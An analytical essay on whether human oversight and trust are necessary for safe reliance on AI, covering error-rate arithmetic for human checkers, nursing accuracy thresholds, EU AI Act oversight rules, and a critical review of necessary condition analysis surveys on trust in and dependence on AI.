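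The same reasoning applies to a safety limit. If an AI is right 80% of the time and the limit is 5% wrong decisions, A has to lie between 75% and 85%. If staff accept 95% of outputs, at least 15% of their decisions must be wrong, and their manager can know this without looking at any patient files. The condition is strictly necessary and follows by arithmetic from a known p, without a survey or an experiment. It is not sufficient, because someone can accept exactly 80% of outputs and still be wrong about every output they reject.

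Final accuracy can mislead too. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation shown to users of an AI that is right 70% of the time. Both raise the users' accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first makes them follow the AI less often, 30% of the time, but only when it is right. The second makes them follow it 90% of the time, and every rejection is a mistake. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equal, even though the second group's checking only turns right answers into wrong ones.

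A person who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate. In one experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, the rates were nearly equal, at about 85% and 87%. On average, such a person never beats the AI in a yes-or-no task, but they can do so by luck. For example, if 7 of 10 outputs are right, someone who follows 7 of the 10 at random has an 18% chance of beating the AI. A small trial in which people outperform the AI is therefore weak evidence that their checking works.

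### How accurate an AI has to be

The calculation can also run in the other direction, from people's behaviour to the accuracy they need from the AI. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, does this with a model in which

error = R(1 − p)

R is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a nurse with no experience and a complex task, the AI has to be right at least 89.4% of the time to keep the error rate under 10%. For a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task, 80.6% is enough.

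This is the earlier formula with a = b and h = 1, meaning that the nurse accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate and always gets the answer right when she rejects one. Near the threshold, inexperienced nurses in the model follow the AI about 94% of the time on complex tasks. If they always followed it, the required accuracy would be exactly 90%, by subtraction, so the 89.4% figure adds little to the limit itself.

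The data behind the calculation have little to do with nursing. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from three experiments in which laypeople used an AI to predict whether people on speed dates would want to meet again, and took the effects of experience and complexity from theory. Tajima calls the thresholds "illustrative" and asks for tests with real nurses.

Tajima also suggests treating the threshold as "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for use in nursing. It is not sufficient because nurses can be wrong when they reject an output, which a second version of the model takes into account. In that version, experienced nurses on simple tasks reject about 43% of outputs even from a perfect AI. If their own judgement is right 70% of the time or less, no AI is accurate enough to bring the error rate under 10%.

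An accuracy of 89% is necessary only if people check as badly as the main model assumes. In a third version of the model, nurses catch half of the wrong outputs they would otherwise have followed, and the accuracy required for a 20% limit drops from 77.9% to 51.6%. A nurse who accepted every right output and corrected half of the wrong ones would meet a 10% limit with an AI that was right only 80% of the time.

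### Required by law

The law can also require a check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This requirement does not apply yet. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product legislation. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

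Human oversight can be legally necessary without being causally necessary for safety, and it can even make a system unsafe. If the AI that errs 4% of the time were a high-risk system, using it without any provision for oversight would be unlawful, even though its error rate is within the 5% safety limit. Adding the nurse who raises the error rate to 8.4% might satisfy an inspector while making the system unsafe. An inspector could object that the nurse's oversight isn't effective, but would need values like a, b and h to prove it.

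Still, one sensible argument for a blanket rule is that legislators can't measure p for every system in every setting, and developers' figures may not hold outside the test. A human check then protects against an AI that is worse than advertised, but only if people can catch its errors.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. One of them, the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, called human oversight and other measures "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence for causal claims like this one.

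Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy these by having an employee approve every output, which leaves the error rate at 1 − p. Another 14 stress that the official must have discretion to override the algorithm, but in Green's reading of the research, people tend to choose badly which outputs to override. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest that the overseer should have authority to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it, and should weigh other information. Green replies that officials usually have that authority already, that explanations often make people more likely to accept wrong outputs, and that training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not remove it.

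Green adds a structural argument, which goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to control its quality. But the formula shows that a checker who is less accurate than the AI can still reduce its errors, provided that she can pick out the outputs that are likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the checker's own choices are right only 70% of the time. If she accepts 95% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, and replaces the rest with her own choices, the error rate falls from 20% to 14.2%. Whether people can pick out errors this well is an empirical question, and Green mentions one exception to his pessimism, a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

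His other main objection is that oversight rules give false security. The formula leaves this out because it holds p fixed. A rule that permits a weak algorithm as long as someone checks it may lead agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have refused. Suppose the hospital buys the AI that is right 80% of the time because a nurse who is right 90% of the time by herself will check it. If she accepts every right output but catches only half of the wrong ones, the error rate is 11%, compared with 10% if the hospital had bought nothing.

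Green's example of false security is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool that isn't allowed to change decisions can't improve them, and Green thinks that if the court doubted the scores, it should have kept judges from using them until the scores improved.

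### The reply from accountability

Someone could accept all of this and still want a person in charge, because oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Green lists several that lawmakers appeal to, including dignity, due process and the principle that officials should respond to each person's circumstances. Above all, somebody should have to answer for a decision that goes wrong.

The reply has merit, because if the aim is for a human to take responsibility for each decision, a human decision-maker is necessary more or less by definition. But this doesn't show that oversight is necessary for safety. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that accountable oversight requires more than a signature. It needs reasons that a third party can retrieve and test, including what would have led to a different decision. He acknowledges that his own examples are anecdotes from software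 projects, but he also cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that anyone could assess, so the pattern was discovered only in a later statistical analysis.

Green answers that oversight rules tend to hold the wrong person accountable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. With p = 0.04, the outcome depends almost entirely on the person doing the checking, and the chief and the vendors decided to put an officer in that position. Green would rather require agencies to justify in writing why they want an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human checks work,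 and win public approval before they use it. This would hold agency leaders accountable for the choice of system, which a rule about the person checking its output does not do. It would also require them to find out how many wrong outputs their staff catch.

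## What surveys using ceiling lines found about AI

Between 2022 and 2026, at least six research teams used ceiling lines to look for what people need before they trust, adopt or come to depend on AI and related technology. They used Dul's method, necessary condition analysis (NCA), which plots each respondent's score for the outcome against their score for a possible condition. The ceiling line is the boundary above which no respondents, or almost none, lie. If the condition is necessary, the upper left corner of the plot is empty, because nobody with a low score for the condition has a high score for the outcome. The method yields an effect size, d, which is the share of the scatter plot that lies empty above the ceiling line. It also yields a p-value, which estimates how often a d that large would arise if the condition and outcome were unrelated. Researchers usually call a condition necessary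 if d is at least 0.1 and p is below 0.05.

Trust passed this test in some of the surveys. But none of the six teams measured whether people relied on AI safely, so their results bear only indirectly on the claim that safe reliance requires trust.

### What people need before they trust a system

A self-driving car combines a familiar technology with a less familiar one. In *Understanding the Necessary Conditions of Multi-Source Trust Transfer in Artificial Intelligence*, Renner, Lins and colleagues (2022) asked whether people have to trust both before they trust the combination. They recruited 432 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 379 after removing people who failed attention checks or rushed. Each participant chose an AI company that they knew, liked and considered trustworthy, such as Google or Amazon, and rated their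 trust in the company and in its technology. Participants did the same for a carmaker, then read about a self-driving car from a partnership between the two companies and rated their trust in the car's technology and in the partnership.

Trust in vehicle technology (d = 0.255, p < 0.001) and trust in AI technology (d = 0.121, p < 0.001) both tested as necessary for trust in the autonomous car's technology. Trust in the carmaker tested as necessary for trust in the partnership (d = 0.286, p < 0.001), but trust in the AI company did not (d = 0.030, p = 0.264). Renner and colleagues had expected all four to be necessary, and they suggest that people may not yet associate AI companies with making cars.

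People needed only modest trust in AI technology to trust the autonomous car's technology. To reach 40% of the range of trust in the car's technology, they needed no more trust in AI than the least trusting respondent had. To reach 60%, they needed 10.8% of the range of trust in AI and 31.2% of the range of trust in vehicle technology. To reach the highest level, they needed 46.3% of the range for AI and 72.1% for vehicles.

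Everyone rated an AI company that they had picked as trustworthy, so these results provide little evidence about people who distrust all AI companies. Such a person might still trust an autonomous car from a carmaker they admire, which would be a counterexample. Renner and colleagues also removed two observations with extreme scores for trust in vehicle technology. This is a common precaution when estimating averages, but it is riskier when testing for necessary conditions, because an extreme case may be what refutes the claim.

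Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Schewe (2024), in *Sufficient vs. Necessary*, tested whether people need transparency before they trust AI systems at work. They collected data from 978 people across two scenarios, one with an automated process and one in which AI assisted people. They divided transparency into several dimensions and found each one necessary for trust. They give no values for d or p in the abstract, but they conclude there that without minimum levels of these dimensions, trust is "fundamentally unachievable".

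That conclusion seems too strong. A ceiling line can show at most that almost nobody in those two scenarios trusted the system without some transparency. An employee who had used an opaque AI system successfully for a year might trust it because of its track record. Even if trust requires transparency, transparency may not be necessary for safety, because safe reliance doesn't require trust.

### What people need before they intend to use a system

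Three of the teams studied intentions. In *Understanding Individuals' Continuance Intention to Use Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Xiao, Chiu and Shen (2024) surveyed 843 drivers in China's Greater Bay Area who had experience with features such as lane departure warnings and automatic emergency braking. The outcome was the intention to keep using these systems. They did not measure trust. All five conditions passed with p below 0.001: perceived usefulness (d = 0.429), perceived safety (0.400), ease of use (0.250), perceived quality (0.250) and satisfaction (0.169).

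Ease of use passed the test for a necessary condition, even though it had no significant direct effect on intention in the statistical model of average effects (p = 0.113). The researchers conclude that drivers need a minimum level of ease before they will keep using a system. But the minimum is very low. On a scale from 1 (highly disagree) to 5 (highly agree), even the strongest intention to continue required only a score of 2 for ease of use. A driver who finds the system fairly hard to use may therefore still fully intend to keep using it.

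The published figures for perceived safety are inconsistent. The paper's bottleneck table, which lists the lowest score for each condition that the ceiling line allows at each level of intention, gives a minimum safety score of 2 at every level above zero. On a five-point scale, that would leave a quarter of the plot empty and give a d of 0.25, but the reported d is 0.400. The mismatch is reversed for perceived quality, which has a d of only 0.250 but a minimum that rises to 3.32, so one of the tables probably has its columns in the wrong order. The appendix also lists three statements about loyalty to "my favorite club" as the measure of satisfaction. These may have been copied by mistake from a sports questionnaire when the paper was prepared, but if drivers did answer them, the satisfaction result doesn't measure satisfaction with cars.

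*Understanding Consumers' Adoption Behavior of Driverless Delivery Vehicles* (Zhou, Espahbod and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from these surveys that people need trust before they adopt a technology. The study measured the intention to adopt these vehicles among 579 residents of Jiangsu Province, China. Trust had an effect size (d) of 0.394 with a stepped ceiling line and 0.266 with a straight one, and both p-values were below 0.001. (A stepped line follows the highest scores exactly, while a straight line drawn through them can leave a few respondents above it.) Attitude, ease of use and usefulness also passed the test for necessity, with similar figures.

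But one of the five statements in the intention questionnaire is about trust: "I trust driverless delivery vehicles to accurately deliver my packages". If the five statements count equally, someone who strongly disagrees with that one and strongly agrees with the other four scores 4.2 out of 5, which is 80% of the way up the scale. People with no trust in the vehicles can't reach the top fifth of the plot, however keen they are to use them. So part of the corner is empty because of how Zhou and colleagues defined intention.

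Another result casts more doubt on the survey. "Technological complexity" also passed as a necessary condition (d = 0.354 with the stepped line). Respondents scored high on it if they agreed that the technology is difficult to understand, that its technical side overwhelms them, and that its interface is too complicated. Taken literally, this would mean that people must find driverless delivery confusing before they intend to use it. Zhou and colleagues instead conclude that people need to find the complexity manageable, which would make sense only if they had reversed the scores. Alternatively, some respondents may have agreed with nearly every statement and others with hardly any, which would leave the upper left corner empty for almost any condition, including trust.

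Even if the result for trust is sound, the required level of trust is not high. The strongest intention to adopt required a trust score 0.192 standard deviations above the average. The median respondent scored 0.404 standard deviations above the average, so more than half of the sample already had enough trust for the strongest intention. Zhou and colleagues warn that a condition can be statistically significant even when people need only a little of it.

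Chen and Chen (2026), in *Fairness, trust, and digital inclusion*, surveyed 520 older adults in three Chinese cities who used digital community services to book appointments, report repairs and pay bills. These services did not necessarily use AI, but the study was better designed to test what comes first. Chen and Chen measured respondents' attitude to the services, encouragement from other people and confidence in managing the tasks in one wave, and their intention to continue using the services in a later wave. They found "moderate ceiling relationships" for all three conditions, though their abstract gives no d or p. Everyone in the sample had used at least one such service in the previous 30 days, so the results apply to continuing to use the services rather than starting.

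### Dependence without much trust

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Addicted to AI?*, came closest to studying reliance as a behaviour. They surveyed 565 trainee teachers in China about their dependence on generative AI, by which they mean turning to AI for tasks one could do alone, struggling to work without it, and accepting its answers without checking them. Of these students, 54% said they ask AI first when they get a task, and 31% said they can't be bothered to verify its conclusions.

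| Possible condition | d | p | Average effect on dependence, other factors held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 0.33 | < 0.001 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Perceived AI literacy | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Trust in AI | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Attachment to AI as if to a person | 0.01 | not given | 0.28 |
| Impulsivity | 0.00 | not given | 0.40 |
| AI anxiety | 0.00 | not given | 0.15 |

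Impulsivity had the largest average effect, but Jiang and Wang found no sign that it was necessary. Social norms, meaning how common AI use is among a student's peers, had little average effect once they controlled for the other factors, but met the test for a necessary condition. They conclude that strong dependence develops only where AI use is normal, while impulsivity and attachment determine how strong it becomes.

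They also advise caution about the result for norms, because AI use was nearly universal among the students' peers. The average score was 5.87 out of 7, so few students fell in the part of the plot where a counterexample could appear. The recruitment method may have made this worse. Students forwarded the questionnaire to one another on the messaging app WeChat, and someone who depends on AI but has no friends who use it was unlikely to receive it.

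Students who trusted AI more tended to depend on it more, with a correlation of 0.41. But the empty corner covered only 8% of the plot, so students with fairly little trust could still report strong dependence. This fits the example of the judge who distrusts COMPAS but follows it anyway, and it suggests that making students more sceptical of AI would not be enough to stop them depending on it. The evidence is limited because the students described their own behaviour and Jiang and Wang measured trust with only two questions. Answers to those questions were slightly less consistent with each other than researchers usually want.

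Perceived AI literacy is the variable in this survey closest to understanding. Its effect size (d = 0.20) is larger than the 0.121 that Renner and colleagues accepted for trust in AI technology, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If it had been significant, the conclusion would have been that students need to consider themselves good with AI before they can become heavily dependent on it, even though more confident students were slightly less dependent on average. Jiang and Wang stress that they measured confidence, not competence. In a follow-up interview, one first-year student reported writing whatever they could without AI, to keep their mind from wasting away, but still handing it a lot of work.

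### What the six surveys measured

The table sorts the surveys by outcome. Where it gives two or more values of d together, the p-value applies to each. The figures for Zhou and colleagues are for the stepped ceiling line.

| Outcome | Survey | People | Passed as necessary | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Renner and colleagues | 379 | Trust in the carmaker (0.286), vehicle technology (0.255), AI technology (0.121); p < 0.001 | Trust in the AI company (0.030; p = 0.264) |
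| Trust | Czernietzki and colleagues | 978 | Several dimensions of transparency; abstract gives no d or p | None mentioned in abstract |
| Intention | Xiao and colleagues | 843 | Usefulness (0.429), safety (0.400), ease of use (0.250), quality (0.250), satisfaction (0.169); p < 0.001 | None |
| Intention | Zhou and colleagues | 579 | Attitude (0.412), trust (0.394), ease of use (0.394), usefulness (0.391), complexity (0.354); p < 0.001 | None |
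| Intention | Chen and Chen | 520 | Attitude, encouragement, perceived control; abstract gives no d or p | None mentioned in abstract |
| Use | Jiang and Wang | 565 | Social norms (0.33; p < 0.001) | AI literacy (0.20; p = 0.07), trust (0.08; p = 0.23), three others (0.01 or less) |
| Appropriate reliance | None | | | |
| Safe reliance | None | | | |

No team compared people's decisions with the right answers, counted harmful errors, or tested oversight as a condition. Only Jiang and Wang included checking the AI's answers in their survey, and they treated failing to check as part of the outcome.

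### Confidence and checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about something closer to safety, though they didn't use ceiling lines. They surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in office and professional work, and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants reported whether they had thought critically during these tasks, for example by setting clear goals, improving their prompts, or checking the output against other sources and their own expertise. After accounting for the type of task and personal characteristics such as age and occupation, the study found that people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

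This suggests that the confidence that helps people adopt AI may also make them check it less. But the survey can't show that confidence causes the lack of checking, or that the lack of checking does any harm. When participants described simply relying on AI, the task was mostly routine or low-stakes, where that may be sensible. Lee and colleagues also distinguish a lack of critical thinking from overreliance, because an output accepted without much thought can still be correct. Participants also mentioned obstacles to critical thinking that had little to do with confidence, such as time pressure and the difficulty of improving an answer on an unfamiliar subject.

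### Why a condition for adoption may not be a condition for safety

Much of the research on adoption is for people who want a product to succeed, so it treats more use as better. Xiao and colleagues advise carmakers on how to keep drivers using assistance systems, and Zhou and colleagues advise delivery companies on how to build consumers' trust. Jiang and Wang, by contrast, treat it as a warning sign that 79% of the trainee teachers they surveyed called AI indispensable to their learning.

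An invented example shows how the conditions for adoption can differ from the conditions for safety. A hospital offers its nurses the AI from the earlier calculation, which is right 80% of the time. Nurses who reject an output make the right choice themselves 90% of the time. As before, at most 5% of decisions may be wrong. A questionnaire scores each nurse's trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

| Trust score | Willing to use the AI? | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Error rate when using it |
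|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | No | 95% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 40 to 70 | Yes | 100% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Above 70 | Yes | 100% | 50% | 11% |

A ceiling-line survey of these nurses' intentions would correctly find that they need a trust score of at least 40 to be willing to use the AI. If use is voluntary, they also need that score to rely on the AI safely. But if the hospital makes everyone use it, the least trusting nurses have the lowest error rate, and trust is no longer necessary for safe reliance.

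Safe reliance in this hospital requires a trust score of 70 or less, whether or not use is voluntary. The survey of intentions would not reveal this limit, because nurses above it are just as willing to use the AI as nurses below it. A manager who saw only the survey might try to raise trust as far as possible, and so push careful nurses into the group that accepts half of the wrong outputs.

The same thing could happen with driver assistance. Xiao and colleagues measured perceived safety with three statements, one of which is that the systems "would act better than me in complex traffic situations". A driver who believes this has a good reason to keep using the system, but also a reason to stop supervising it, even though Xiao and colleagues say drivers still have to supervise. If the belief is wrong, it makes the driver more likely to use the system and less likely to notice when it fails.

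## Why survey data cannot establish necessity alone

When trust passes the ceiling-line test in a survey, few or no respondents combined low trust with a high outcome. Trust is necessary only if nobody could combine them. The combination might also be rare or absent because the survey reached few people with low trust, because trust helps but isn't necessary, or because of how the researchers wrote the questionnaire.

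Jan Dul, who developed the method, accepts this. In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do When Applied Properly*, Dul, Vis and Goertz (2018) defend the method against a critic but concede in a note that it cannot conclusively establish causality by itself. The dispute is over how strongly an empty corner supports a claim of necessity and what researchers have to add to it.

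### How many people could have filled the corner

Suppose a survey of 500 office workers finds that none of the 12 with low trust relies on AI safely. If a share r of all low-trust workers relied on it safely, the chance of finding none among 12 would be (1 − r)^12. This chance falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

If a survey of 500 people includes 12 workers with low trust, and none of the 12 relies on AI safely, the true rate of safe reliance among low-trust workers could still be as high as about 22%, using the usual 95% bound. If none of 300 low-trust workers relied on AI safely, the bound would be about 1%. Lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 low-trust workers, and no sample can lower it to zero. The other 488 people in the survey don't help test whether trust is necessary, because someone with high trust can't be a counterexample. Researchers usually emphasize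 the size of the whole sample, but readers need to know how many respondents scored low on the condition.

Small samples also make d too large. The stepped ceiling line follows the highest outcome that anyone has reached at or below each level of the condition. The scope is the rectangle of possible or observed scores within which researchers measure the empty area. If it is fixed, for example at 1 to 7 on both scales, an extra respondent can only shrink the empty area or leave it alone. A spot in the plot counts as empty if no respondent has both a lower condition and a higher outcome. For n respondents whose scores are spread evenly over the scope, and whose condition and outcome are completely unrelated, averaging over all spots gives

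average d = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)) / (n + 1)

| Respondents | Average d when condition and outcome are unrelated |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.02 |

With fewer than about 40 respondents, the effect size d for two unrelated variables will on average exceed the usual minimum of 0.1. If researchers instead take the scope from the lowest and highest observed scores, a new respondent with an extreme score can enlarge the scope and either raise or lower d.

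Dul makes the same point about coverage. If a sample contains few cases near the true boundary, the estimated ceiling is too low and d is too high. He suggests checking that at least 5% of cases lie on or close to the ceiling line and that they are spread along it. In a survey of 500, that means at least 25 people, some of them at the low end of the condition. The check is sensible, but it can't reveal people the survey never reached.

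### What the permutation test rules out

Researchers use a permutation test to account for chance. Software shuffles the outcome scores among the respondents thousands of times, which breaks any link with the condition, and recalculates d after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which d is at least as large as in the real data.

The test can give a statistically significant result even with a very small sample. *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, from an online guide to the method, points out that four cases allow 24 different pairings of scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. Suppose four people have trust scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and each person's reliance score equals their trust score. The stepped line gives d = 0.67 with p = 0.042, so trust would pass the test as necessary for reliance with only four people in the sample.

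The test addresses an early criticism. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, showed by simulation that d depends on how skewed the scores are. It tends to be larger when most people score high on the condition and few score high on the outcome. Suppose 10% of people have low trust in AI, 10% rely on it heavily, and the two are unrelated. Only 1% of people would be in the upper left corner, with low trust and heavy reliance, so a survey of 100 people has a 37% chance of finding nobody there. Sorjonen and colleagues concluded that at least some published results were no larger than skewness alone would produce.

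ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a web page from Dul's university in Rotterdam, calls this a valid observation but says that the permutation test detects the problem. That seems right, because shuffling doesn't change the skewness of either variable. If two unrelated variables are skewed in a way that makes d large, d will be large in the shuffled data too, so the p-value will be high.

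But a researcher who rejects "unrelated" has not shown "necessary". Suppose the quality of someone's reliance on AI is the average of k independent factors, such as trust, skill and time to check, each scored from 0 to 1. Someone who scores x on one factor can reach at most

(x + k − 1) / k

and only if every other factor is at 1. The area above this line is a triangle with height 1/k and base 1, so every factor has a true d of 1/(2k). That is 0.25 for two factors and 0.10 for five. All five would reach the usual minimum effect size. They would also have low p-values in a survey of a few hundred people, because each one really is related to the outcome (the correlation is 1/√5, or 0.45, if scores are evenly spread).

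The factors partly compensate for each other. If the outcome is the average of trust and skill, a person who scores 0.4 on trust and 0.8 on skill reaches the same 0.6 as a person with the scores reversed. A trust score of 0.4 rules out only outcomes above 0.7, the most a person with that score can reach with perfect skill.

Dul would probably not call this a false alarm. He uses the sum of two factors to illustrate a ceiling, and treats each factor's line as a limit in its own right. He is right that nobody can get a perfect average with a zero on one factor. But on this view, almost anything that raises a score with a maximum is necessary for the very highest scores, which is a much weaker claim than people mean when they say "only if you trust it."

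A real survey would exaggerate the effect further. With five evenly spread factors, someone with low trust gets close to the ceiling only if the other four factors are all close to 1. The chance that all four exceed 0.9 is one in 10,000, so a survey of a few hundred people would probably include no one like this, and the corner would look emptier than it should.

### The argument over correlation

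Sorjonen and Melin (2019), in *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, found in simulations that the permutation test gives significant results even when the true necessity effect is very weak, unless the sample is very small. In some situations, significance also rose as the condition became more sufficient for the outcome, which they called paradoxical for a method that looks for conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. This is less surprising given that a strong correlation leaves fewer points in both the upper left and lower right corners of a scatter plot. A more recent preprint, *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis*, also attributes some necessity effects to correlations.

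Dul, van der Laan and colleagues replied that a low p-value is grounds for rejecting the null hypothesis (here, that the two variables are unrelated), and that the test helps researchers avoid rejecting it when it is true. ERIM adds that no test of a null hypothesis can identify a particular alternative hypothesis.

Sorjonen and Melin treated this as an admission. In *An extended version of Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) allows more specific conclusions* (2022), they wrote that the method detects only "some unspecified type of non-randomness". They used their extended version to re-examine a claim that well-being is necessary for resilience, with data from 533 Filipino adults in COVID-19 quarantine. A year later they published *Necessary condition analysis has either low specificity or low sensitivity* (2023). Low specificity means that the method flags conditions that are not necessary,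 and low sensitivity means that it misses ones that are.

ERIM responds that the p-value is one of three requirements, along with a large enough d and a theory that explains why the condition is necessary. It also says that simulations show high sensitivity and specificity when people apply the method correctly. But the five factors in the averaging example pass on both d and p, so researchers have only the theory to distinguish a factor that people need from one that merely helps.

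Dul writes in his book that the same data can support several causal explanations: the condition causes the outcome, the outcome causes the condition, something else causes both, or the pattern is chance. A correlation could in principle come from a contributing cause or a necessary one. He therefore asks for a theory that explains why every case with the outcome has the condition, why the outcome doesn't occur without it, why nothing else can make up for its absence, and why the condition comes before the outcome.

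The hardest requirement to meet in showing that trust is necessary for safe reliance is that nothing else can make up for a lack of trust. A researcher would have to explain why a hospital can't just require nurses to follow an accurate tool they don't trust, and a scatter plot of questionnaire scores can't help explain that.

### Significant but tiny

Zhou and colleagues warned that a condition can be significant and still limit hardly anyone. In *The temperature of connection*, Chen and Chen (2026) surveyed residents of four neighbourhoods in Zhejiang, China, that use AI for services such as elder care, security and property management. They applied the test to seven possible conditions for residents' well-being. The paper mostly reports a final sample of 452, but gives it once as 412.

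| Possible condition for well-being | Stepped line: d (p) | Straight line: d (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the system | 0.003 (0.010) | 0.001 (0.010) |
| Usefulness | 0.014 (0.024) | 0.013 (0.024) |
| Ease of use | 0.011 (0.044) | 0.006 (0.092) |
| Speed of service | 0.016 (0.003) | 0.014 (0.003) |
| Digital attachment | 0.019 (0.004) | 0.045 (< 0.001) |
| Intention to keep using it | 0.016 (0.011) | 0.014 (0.012) |
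| Visual appeal | 0.042 (0.103) | 0.059 (0.121) |

Six of the seven are significant on at least one line. (The values of d for visual appeal look like errors, since the paper's own figures for the empty area and the scope imply about 0.01.) But an effect size of 0.003 means that the empty corner covers 0.3% of the plot, so residents who thought the system unreliable could be nearly as happy as anyone else.

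Chen and Chen conclude that none of the seven conditions is necessary, which is surely right. But six of them satisfy the paper's stated decision rule, which is p below 0.05 and d above zero. Chen and Chen reached their conclusion by ignoring this rule and looking at effect sizes.

A condition can also fail the significance test despite having a much larger empty corner. In *Fairness, trust, and digital inclusion*, the survey of older users of community services, one condition had a d of 0.109 on the stepped line. Its empty corner is more than 30 times as large as the one for reliability in the neighbourhood study, but shuffled data produced corners at least that large about 12% of the time (p = 0.119). Attitude, encouragement from other people and perceived control passed easily, with values of d from 0.155 to 0.200. Trust did not pass (d = 0.054, p = 0.34), and it also failed in Jiang and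 Wang's survey of trainee teachers.

### Looking in the wrong corner

A researcher who codes the scores backwards can draw the wrong conclusion even from perfect data. This problem was central to the exchange between Dul and Alrik Thiem, who argued in a comment that NCA doesn't find what it is meant to find. Thiem preferred Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which is used to find combinations of conditions that are sufficient for an outcome. He invented a data set of 2,232 applicants to a university that admits only people with a high score on an entrance test.

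| | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 0 | 0 | 264 |
| Not admitted | 768 | 768 | 432 |

Thiem's analysis did not identify a high score as necessary because, according to Dul and colleagues, he had coded low scores as 2 and high scores as 0, so the software tested whether applicants needed a low score. He also used straight ceiling lines, which don't suit a condition with three levels. With the right coding and the stepped line, d is 1, the largest possible value, and no applicant is an exception.

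Thiem also objected that the method doesn't recover the more than 11,000 possible routes to admission. Dul and colleagues replied that the method is meant to find only the conditions that every route shares.

Their reply is convincing on both points, but it shows only that the method finds a necessary condition in data built to contain one. It doesn't show that the method avoids reporting a necessary condition when the condition merely helps. A survey researcher doesn't know in advance whether a condition is necessary or only helpful. The coding problem is also easy to repeat with questionnaires, where some statements express more of a quality and others less.

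### When both scores come from the same questionnaire

Some respondents in the delivery-vehicle survey may have agreed with nearly every statement, and this tendency alone can produce a large empty corner. Suppose trust and reliance are unrelated, but half of each score reflects the tendency to agree and the other half reflects the person's actual trust or reliance, all measured from 0 to 1. Someone with a trust score of 0 must have no tendency to agree, so their reliance score can't be higher than 0.5. This limit rises to 0.75 at a trust score of 0.25 and disappears at a trust score of 0.5. The empty triangle has an area of ½ × 0.5 × 0.5, giving a d of 0.125. The correlation between the scores is 0.5, so a survey of ordinary size would also produce a low p-value. Trust would then appear to be a necessary condition for reliance only because of how people answer questionnaires.

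Common checks can miss this kind of bias. Chen and Chen looked for it with variance inflation factors, which measure how well the rest of the data predict each answer. Their factors were between 1.6 and 2.0, and they took values below 3 to mean there was no serious bias. In the invented example, the factor would be 1.33, which is also below 3. A better check is to include a condition that can't plausibly be necessary and see whether it passes the necessity test. Better still, researchers can take the outcome from another source. Chen and Chen suggest usage logs and service records for future studies.

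Studies of safe reliance need a source of data besides surveys in nearly every case, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. A nurse who trusts the AI and never checks it may sincerely say that it has caused no errors. A nurse who distrusts it and checks everything will remember several wrong outputs, and may rate her experience as less safe even though she caught them all. On a plot of safety against trust, self-reports would then move trusting users up and distrustful users down. That would empty the low-trust, high-safety corner, and the empty corner would be taken as evidence that safety requires trust.

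A condition can also appear necessary because of how the outcome is calculated. In *When Is Improvement Possible?*, Meneguzzo and Todisco (2026) applied ceiling lines to data from 462 inpatients with eating disorders and found that reliable improvement required some impairment in daily life at admission (d = 0.167, p = 0.011). They note that this may partly reflect a mathematical constraint, since patients with mild symptoms have little room to improve and also tend to report less impairment. A survey of how much an AI tool has reduced people's mistakes would have the same flaw, because only people who used to make many mistakes can report a large reduction.

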